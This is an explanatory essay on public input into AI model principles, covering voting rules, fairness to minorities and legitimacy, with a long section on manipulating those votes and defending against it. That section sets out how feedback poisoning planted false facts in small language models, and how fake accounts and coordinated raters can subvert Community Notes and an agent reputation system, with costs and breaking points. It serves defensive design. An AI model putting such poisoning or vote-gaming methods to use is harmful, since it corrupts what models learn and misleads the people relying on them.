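For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, or vote on its wording.

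OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50 percent. The reasoning model had also learned from human preference data, so the agreement may be partly due to that training rather than to the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

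Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's comments and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

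OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on an AI vendor's site, lists three of the outcomes.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified that the model may write it |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Rejected, despite substantial support |
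| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite participants' support |

OpenAI rejected the second change because it risked large-scale political targeting of individuals. This is a fair objection to both the proposal and the method, since someone who ranks four answers to a single request can see whether an answer is useful, but not what happens when a campaign makes the same request a million times. Still, if a company already considers a subject too risky to leave to participants, it should tell them before they vote.

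The consultation was advisory, and later developments haven't changed that. In a follow-up, OpenAI reused the prompts to study the criteria people used to judge answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in, but doesn't promise to follow the results. Allen and colleagues also mention OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded experiments in collective decisions about model behaviour.

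### Quadratic votes and unequal voting power

Polis counts an indifferent "agree" the same as a passionate one. *Quadratic voting* lets people express how much they care. Each person gets a budget of tokens, and casting *v* votes for an option uses *v*² tokens. One vote uses 1 token, two use 4 and ten use 100. The tenth vote uses 19 tokens by itself, so it makes sense to cast many votes only for the options that matter most to you.

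Quadratic voting also reduces the advantage of people who have more tokens. Suppose 100 residents share 10,000 tokens, and 20 of them hold 400 each while the other 80 hold 25 each. If a token is worth one vote, the 20 residents have 80 percent of the votes. If each resident spends all their tokens on a single option under quadratic voting, the 20 get 20 votes each and the 80 get 5 each, so each group has 400 votes. The 20 still have half the votes despite being a fifth of the residents, but they no longer have a majority.

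In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested both rules with 114 American users of generative AI. Participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on how to improve such interpretations. The software, Inclusive.AI, randomly assigned each person to quadratic voting or to weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. It also distributed the tokens either equally or in a 20/80 split, with a fifth of the participants holding 80 percent of them. On average, people divided their tokens as follows.

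| Voting rule and power | People | More specific facts | Speakers' emotions | User feedback | Keep current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

The four options came in the same order under every voting method, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that the method significantly influences outcomes. The options' shares varied, but with about 30 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The shares are also averages of how individuals spent their tokens, regardless of how many they had, so they don't show which option would have won if the people with most of the tokens had more say.

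Participants with equal voting power rated the process about 0.8 points higher for political equality on a five-point scale. Quadratic voting and equal power each seemed to reduce worry about unexpected outcomes by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but in the regression, nearly all of this reduction appears to come from the groups that had both. Sharma and colleagues asked about many aspects of the process, so a few of the weaker effects may be due to chance. Some participants also doubted that anyone would act on the result, and no voting rule can fix that problem.

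A designer who uses quadratic voting for principles has to merge duplicates carefully. Someone who spends 100 tokens on one principle gets 10 votes. If the list contains four near-copies of it, the same person can spend 25 tokens on each and get 20 votes in total.

### Who votes, and what they can choose

About half of the people in the Inclusive.AI experiment were Democrats and 22 percent were Republicans. If groups differ on a principle, an unbalanced sample can change the result. Suppose half the town uses the bus and half drives, and 80 percent of bus users and 40 percent of drivers support a principle. Support in the whole town is 60 percent. If 70 bus users and 30 drivers vote, support among voters is 68 percent, enough to pass a 65 percent threshold.

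The town can correct this by giving each voter a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the voters

Each bus user then counts for 0.71 and each driver for 1.67, which brings support back to 60 percent. These weights correct for who took part and don't reflect voters' track records. They can't restore the opinions of people who are missing altogether, and using them means assuming that the 30 drivers who voted think like those who didn't. Even in a perfectly random sample, the opinions of small groups are hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2 percent of the population has about 20 members, and the margin of error on their opinion can reach 22 percentage points.

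A representative set of voters can still produce a skewed result if they have a poor range of answers to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers picked answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

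Developers usually have a model write the answers that people then rate. Someone who is grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, that person has to vote for a secular one, and the model learns that people prefer it. Recruiting more religious voters wouldn't help, because they would be choosing from the same answers. Only 15 percent of the sets of four answers produced in the usual way included one that leaned towards traditional values.

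Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by asking one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent. In a separate test, an AI judge chose answers according to a particular value, and the team trained models on those choices. Training on choices among the usual answers hardly moved the models towards that value, but models trained on choices among the diverse answers beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The team then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. OpenAI did something similar in its consultation, where three of the four answers to each prompt represented different realistic opinions.

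The list of proposals also limits what a vote on written principles can produce. If nobody proposes a principle about parole officers, nobody can vote for one, so organisers should look for missing proposals as well as missing voters.

### Treating minorities fairly over several votes

Choosing a constitution means choosing a set of principles. Bachmann and colleagues connect this with multi-winner voting, the part of social choice theory that deals with electing committees. They point out that Collective Constitutional AI offered no formal guarantees of fairness, and suggest using existing theory to compare voting rules, though they don't recommend one.

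The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal. Suppose the town's constitution has room for ten principles. All 100 residents support three of the proposals. Sixty of them also support many others that the remaining 40 oppose, and those 40 have a long list of their own.

| Rule | Shared principles | From the group of 60 | From the group of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 3 | 7 | 0 |
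| High support required in both groups | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In proportional approval voting, a resident's support counts fully for the first chosen principle they approve of, half for the second, a third for the third and so on. A group's support therefore counts less towards the next principle with each one it has already won.

Proportional rules work well for committees because members with different views can negotiate. But when two principles conflict, such as protecting free speech and avoiding anything offensive, the model has to choose between them, and the voters have no control over how. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model. Support across groups therefore seems the better test for a single set of rules that applies to everyone, even if it gives a shorter list. Proportional rules suit separate decisions,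 such as which subjects the assistant should learn next.

A town that votes repeatedly can also balance results over time, which social choice theorists call temporal fairness. Bachmann and colleagues describe the usual standard, which is that a group should be able to influence at least as large a share of the decisions as its share of the stakeholders. One way to approach this is to divide each resident's original weight by one plus the number of votes they have already won. Suppose the groups of 60 and 40 disagree on five decisions in a row. The larger group wins the first by 60 to 40. Its members' weight then falls to a half, so the smaller group wins the second by 40 to 30. After five votes, the larger group has won three and the smaller group two. Without the weighting, the larger group would have won all five.

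Taking turns would be a bad way to decide what is true or whether the assistant should help someone commit fraud. It also ignores how much each decision matters to a group, which Bachmann and colleagues would like fairness rules to take into account.

Minorities can also gain from a better record of the votes they lose. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking each principle as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested principle has a main version and one or more minority versions, and the record notes who supported each and why. To keep people from using the contested label to avoid hard decisions, anyone who requests it must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. An underdetermined principle deliberately leaves a matter open, for instance when two countries' laws conflict.

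A minority version kept on record can be adopted if opinion changes, much as a later court can adopt a dissenting judge's opinion. The record also shows whether the same people lose every time. It is less clear what the model should do with a contested principle. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both views, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a person.

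### The dispute over legitimacy

Those who defend public votes doubt that developers should choose a model's principles alone. Anthropic's announcement of its experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set these values. Huang and colleagues cite the AI ethics researcher Abeba Birhane for the point that people whom a system harms disproportionately are well placed to recognise the harm. They also cite her work with others on the difference between inclusion and participation. Training data may include the writing of millions of people who have no say in the model. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) goes further and argues for giving specific communities control over models for their own uses.

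Public input can also raise issues that staff miss. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would have been unlikely to come up with the Second Life Project's rule about parole officers. A developer could have learned about the issue by interviewing the members, so this example alone is not an argument for voting. A vote adds evidence of how widely people share a concern and makes the concern harder for the developer to ignore.

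Critics reply that these votes represent very few people. About 1,000 Americans can't speak for a model's users in other countries, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as promising but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule, under which the principles most participants choose also govern those who disagreed. Requiring support from both opinion groups partly answers this objection because it kept a large group from outvoting a small one, but it didn't protect people who were outnumbered within their own group.

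Organisers also influence the result through the questions they ask. Principles in Anthropic's own constitution directly inspired seven of the 21 example statements in its experiment. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples made much difference, because only the first participants were especially likely to see them. The broad wording of principles is probably a bigger problem. People can all vote for "be unbiased" and then disagree about which answers are unbiased. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. The town could do this by having residents vote on three sample answers alongside each principle.

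Another objection is that some of these decisions belong elsewhere. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that democratising AI duplicates the work of existing institutions, demands a lot of people's time and can create moral problems of its own. He would rather make existing public administration more democratic. His argument is convincing for questions that the law already settles, such as whether an assistant may reveal someone's medical records, and for questions that need expertise, such as which symptoms require an ambulance. But no law specifies how a chatbot should discuss a cycle lane, so a company's staff will decide that if the public doesn't.

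Beltoft and colleagues propose a design in which human rights and basic safety limits are settled from the start, and any citizen can propose or contest other principles. A committee then decides, with some seats for developers and the rest for citizens chosen by lot. Random selection prevents the keenest volunteers from filling the citizen seats, provided that most of those invited accept. If only 50 of 1,000 people accept, those seats go to the 5 percent who wanted to join. The committee also needs enough time. In a simulation of a 50-member committee with no dishonest participants, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77 percent of the harmless proposals had been added to the constitution.

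The hardest objection to answer is that the company still makes the final decision. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which separates real power from tokenism, meaning consultation that nobody has to act on. They don't reject consultation, but they want organisers to be clear about whether they are offering that or real power. Even in their own design, public proposals count as tokenism, and only the committee has power. They admit that it is hard to design a process that prevents the public's contributions from being ignored.

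A commitment made before the vote makes it harder for the town to ignore the result. The town could promise to adopt every principle with at least 70 percent support in both groups unless its lawyers find it unlawful, and to publish the reasons for any refusal within 30 days. It could also publish the assistant's answers to 50 test questions before and after the change, so that residents can see whether the principle had any effect. Conditions can weaken such a commitment. Before its 2012 vote, Facebook promised to be bound by the result only if more than 300 million people voted.

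## Manipulation of votes, and how to detect and undo it

Without a quorum, one person can change what an AI system learns. Preference training often has no quorum, so each rating counts whether or not anyone else agrees with it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could plant false facts in small language models trained on feedback. The study simulated the feedback and used open models with about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to commercial systems, which may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. The false facts appeared mainly when a model had to choose between two answers, and rarely when it answered an open question.

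With a quorum, a manipulator needs more votes. They can recruit other people or vote through many accounts (a fake-account or Sybil attack). In the town's queue, an entry needs four yes votes out of five, and honest residents judge correctly 80 percent of the time.

| Fake accounts among the five voters | Bad entry approved if they vote yes | Good entry rejected if they vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 26% |
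| 1 | 2.7% | 59% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

If an entry needs four of five votes to pass, two accounts can block it, but forcing it through takes four. The strict threshold that keeps out bad entries also makes good ones easier to block. Under a three-of-five rule, blocking an entry and forcing one through would each take three accounts.

### Fake accounts in a live reputation system

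ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a public system on several blockchains where people and AI agents leave feedback on other agents so that strangers can decide which ones to trust. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) searched more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three of those blockchains for accounts that seemed to act together. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base.

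Without the flagged feedback, 16 percent of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 percent on Base. Ethereum's share is much lower, probably because suspicious reviewers there concentrated on fewer agents. Reviewers were flagged based on patterns, so some of them may be honest.

The median cost of manipulation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Feedback rarely referred to a transaction that anyone could check. Requiring proof of a real purchase would at least make each fake review cost as much as the service.

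### A simulated attack on Community Notes

Fake accounts that all vote the same way should have less influence under a bridging rule. But it is hard to measure how well such a rule resists dishonest voters, because nobody knows which real notes deserve approval. Truong and colleagues at Indiana University therefore ran X's open-source scoring program on simulated ratings. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. Each simulated note had a true helpfulness score and a true viewpoint, so the team knew whether the program should publish it.

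They measured four error rates. In the example below, 250 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the program publishes 150 of the helpful notes and 75 unhelpful ones.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 100 of 250, or 40% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 75 of 225, or 33% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 75 of 750, or 10% |
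| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 100 of 775, or 13% |

Suppression is the share of helpful notes that are rejected, and infiltration is the share of unhelpful notes that are approved. Infiltration can be low while pollution is high, because most proposed notes are unhelpful and even a small share of them is a large number.

The program did well when it had plenty of data. In a test where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes, and 7 percent of the notes it published were unhelpful. But real contributors rate only a few of the notes, and with ratings as sparse as X's, the program withheld many helpful notes even though every rater was honest. Truong and colleagues report in one passage that this suppression was 30 to 40 percent in their baseline scenario, and in another that it was above 40 percent in all scenarios.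 Suppression exceeded 80 percent when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 percent of published notes were unhelpful. Infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20 percent.

The team then added dishonest raters, who acted without coordinating. They rated unhelpful notes normally but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, the program withheld every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. When they did it only about 70 percent of the time, causing the same failure took more than 20 percent of raters.

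The breakdown is abrupt because of the program's track-record check, which drops raters whose ratings too rarely match the final status of notes. When dishonest raters are few, the check removes nearly all of them. Above about 12 percent, they change so many results that their own ratings start to match, and the program keeps them. Any reputation score based on agreement with outcomes could fail in this way.

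In another version, the dishonest raters targeted only helpful notes that leaned towards one side. When about 20 percent of raters were dishonest, the publication rate of the targeted notes fell from about 20 percent to about 1 percent, while notes from the other side were hardly affected. Most of the raters that the track-record check removed were honest. Between 5 and 19 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other.

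### How far the simulation matches X

Truong and colleagues matched the simulation to X's data on the mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings and on how many ratings each note received and each rater gave. They had to choose other values, such as how polarised the raters were, because many different values fit the data.

The simulated raters also followed the formula that the program uses to interpret ratings, with a single scale of viewpoints. This should favour the program, so its errors with honest raters are hard to dismiss. But many of those errors were small. A note just below the cutoff counted as unhelpful, and when all raters were honest, the published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

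The attack is less realistic. X's dataset had about 1.15 million raters, so 12 percent would be 138,000 people. A smaller group might do the same damage if its members were very active, since the simulation spread dishonesty evenly between busy and occasional raters. After the track-record check, the simulation also decided whether to publish a note from its helpfulness and viewpoint scores alone. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that the live system also looks for raters who vote together and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

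The audit of vaccine notes found far fewer bad notes than the simulation did, although it measured accuracy, not helpfulness. The 12 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of X's breaking point. The more useful result for designers is that a queue can seem to work despite dishonest voters until shortly before it fails completely.

### Faked agreement and organised down-voting

A small group can also try to fake agreement between opposing sides with accounts that appear to hold different views. Selvam and colleagues calculated from X's data up to January 2025 that fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could have given helpful status to as many as 10.7 percent of recent notes with below-median scores. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note.

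The calculation covers only the core scoring formula and leaves out the people who rate a note once it is visible and may vote it down again. The team did not manipulate any notes on the live site. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X added a safeguard against this kind of attack before the paper came out.

Real people can also manipulate votes from their own accounts. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that two Telegram channels, including the one that asked its subscribers to vote down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy, made at least twenty similar requests about notes on their own X posts. CJR gives the outcome only for the Kennedy note, which lost its helpful status. About 30 percent of displayed notes eventually lose that status, so the request may not have been the cause. The requests still show that people try to organise votes against corrections of their own posts,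 and checking the subscribers' identities would not stop them.

### What each defence stops and costs

Every defence lets some manipulation through, and each has a cost.

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Cheap fake accounts | Real people acting together | Excludes honest people who can't or won't identify themselves |
| Cap on one person's influence | One very active voter deciding many items | One person with many accounts | Fewer votes from the keenest volunteers |
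| Confirmations from separate organisations | A company approving its own items | Organisations that cooperate | Items that few organisations use stay undecided |
| Random assignment of reviewers | Groups that choose which items to vote on | Someone with a large share of all accounts | Slower votes, sometimes from people who don't know the subject |
| Delay before an item takes effect | A sudden rush of votes | Patient manipulators | Good items arrive late |
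| Alerts on unusual voting | Careless coordination | Manipulators who vary their votes | False alarms and staff time |

Identity checks work by making accounts more expensive. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs about $3 a month, which accounts for almost all of the $30 in their estimate. Giving new accounts a low trust weight also helps, but Johnson warns that enough new identities can still outweigh trusted voters, and that a waiting period does little to stop anyone patient. For example, 23 new accounts with a weight of 0.1 each outweigh one resident with a weight of 2.20. When the voters are AI agents, an operator could create that many in minutes.

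There is some evidence for limiting the most active voters. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20 percent of raters supplied 80 percent of ratings, and that the most active were also the most politically one-sided. When they removed the ten most active raters and reran the scoring program, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3 percent) lost helpful status. Few communities would knowingly let ten people out of about 1.3 million decide the status of thousands of notes. However, those ten may have been honest, and removing any large block of ratings would change some results.

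A strict cap discards useful work, which does the most harm when a queue is already short of reviewers. X instead recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters and asks for more ratings if the score is too low. The town could similarly recount each entry without its busiest voters and collect more votes only when the result changes.

Requiring confirmations from separate organisations suits knowledge that companies share, as in cq's design. A cash deposit that contributors lose if their entry turns out to be bad is a poor substitute, because a rich company may accept the loss to promote its own product (Wilson, 2026, *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*).

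Random assignment is probably the strongest defence on the list, because it works against both fake accounts and organised groups. Suppose the software picks five voters at random for each of the town's entries, and two votes are enough to block an entry. Someone who controls 20 of 1,000 accounts could block a particular entry only 0.4 percent of the time. To block it half the time, they would need about 31 percent of all accounts. For specialised subjects, the town can pick voters at random from residents who know the subject.

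X's new safeguard is a version of this. Anyone may still rate any note, but the program also calculates a score using only the ratings that X asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't get helpful status. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1 percent of users would multiply the number of accounts a manipulator needs by 100, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000 per note. X's safeguard keeps bad notes from appearing, but it doesn't protect a good note from people who organise to vote it down.

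A delay gives the other checks time to work. It does little harm when a bus entry will be valid for months, but much more when a correction is for a post that most people will see today. The town could wait a day before using ordinary entries and let staff release urgent ones sooner.

### Why alerts need a person to check them

Many alerts flag voters who agree with each other suspiciously often. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system in which AI models rank one another's answers. For each pair of participants, the system compares how often one favours the other with the rate expected by chance, and reduces the influence of pairs whose rate is far higher.

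Honest voters also agree by chance. Two residents who each judge correctly 80 percent of the time will agree on 68 percent of items. If 200 such residents vote independently and honestly on the same 20 entries, about nine of the 19,900 possible pairs will agree on every entry. With 40 shared entries, the expected number falls almost to zero. People who rely on the same outdated website will agree more often than this without coordinating. An alert should therefore prompt a review of the accounts, not automatic removal.

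Manipulators can also learn what an alert looks for. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this in a different setting, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One filter gave no weight to participants whose contributions were too alike. It worked even when identical fakes made up 60 percent of participants, but failed once the fakes varied their contributions. Some other filters worked against the varied fakes when these were a minority. Alerts are therefore useful alongside limits on who can vote, but they are a weak replacement for those limits.

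### Warning signs to monitor

Whoever runs a queue can watch for several patterns in its records:

- Approvals on one subject, or of items that favour one side, fall sharply.
- An item gets a burst of votes, especially from new or rarely used accounts, or soon after someone shares a link to it.
- The same accounts keep voting on the same items and agree more often than their accuracy would predict.
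- The result changes when a few very active voters are left out.
- People whom the software asked to vote reach a different result from people who came to the item on their own.
- One person or organisation supplies an unusually large share of the entries on a subject.

Each of these can have a harmless cause, so it helps to know how much variation is normal. If the town usually approves 52 percent of proposals and gets 40 a month about cycling, between about 15 and 27 should be approved in most months. Ten approvals would be worth investigating, though the proposals may have been worse that month. Staff can check this by having new, randomly chosen voters judge some of the rejected ones.

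Staff should sort items by subject or side without relying on the votes. Truong and colleagues found that the program's estimates of each note's viewpoint became less accurate under attack, so anyone using them could miss which side the attackers had targeted.

A falling approval rate also won't reveal every attack. When dishonest raters vote against good items of all kinds, there is no untouched group to compare with. Truong and colleagues expect the damage to be hard to detect unless somebody independently checks the published notes. Random audits are still the best protection here, if the auditors take their time. *First Line of Defense for cq* acknowledges that a developer facing a deadline may approve entries without checking them properly.

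### Undoing a manipulated vote

The town can undo a vote only if it has kept the right records. For each entry, it needs to know who proposed it, which accounts voted, when and how they voted, how much weight each had, and which rule applied. For each version of a model, it needs a saved copy and a list of the entries and votes used in training.

If the town discovers that one person controlled 30 accounts, it can remove those accounts' votes and recount every entry they voted on. An entry that passed by four votes to one, with two fake votes in favour, now has two for and one against. It no longer has a quorum, but it may still be true, so it should go back into the queue for new voters to decide. Entries that the accounts helped to block should also get another vote. The town then has to recalculate everyone's trust weights, because the system lowered some residents' weights for disagreeing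 with results that the fake votes had decided.

The removed votes should stay in the record, marked as invalid. ERC-8004 treats withdrawn feedback this way, so anyone can still examine it. If the town erased the votes instead, it couldn't study how the attack worked or correct a mistaken accusation.

An editor can quickly correct a knowledge store by deleting the false entry. If the town has logged which answers used the entry, it can also warn the residents who received them. Copies are harder to remove, because other programs may have saved the entry in stores that the town doesn't control. According to *cq exchange*, Mozilla.ai's staff have so far chosen the entries in cq's public store, which limits the risk until outside nominations open.

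If the votes have changed a model's weights, the town has to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or retrain. Restoring is faster, but the town first has to find out when the manipulation began. Suppose it trains a new version every month and discovers in late June that the fake accounts started voting in March. The last clean version may date from early March, and restoring it would also remove more than three months of good changes.

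Retraining can keep those changes, but it takes computing time, and the town has to test the new model before releasing it. Any other models that learned from the same votes also need retraining. At X, for example, ratings train both the filters that select AI-written notes and one of the models that write them. If the town had a similar setup and corrected only the writing model, the filters could keep favouring the kind of answer that the fake votes had rewarded.

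The result of retraining is uncertain because investigators may not find every bad vote. Hillel and colleagues found that even a large amount of honest feedback did not cancel the effect of manipulated examples in their small models. In multiple-choice tests about false financial news, a model trained on 100 manipulated examples and 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without the manipulated examples. The number of manipulated examples mattered more than their share. If the town finds and removes 900 of 1,000 bad examples, the remaining 100 could still have an effect.

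Training the existing model further on corrections is cheaper, but it may fix only the answers to questions the town thinks of. General tests are little help in finding the rest, since the manipulated models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored about the same as before on a test of general knowledge. The town would need to ask about each affected subject in many different ways and compare the answers with those of the last clean version. Even if it found no remaining effect, there could still be one.

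Facts such as bus times are therefore safer in the knowledge store, where an editor can delete them. If the town still wants to train on votes, it can first hold them for a month, audit a sample and remove suspicious accounts, to catch most manipulation before it reaches the weights.
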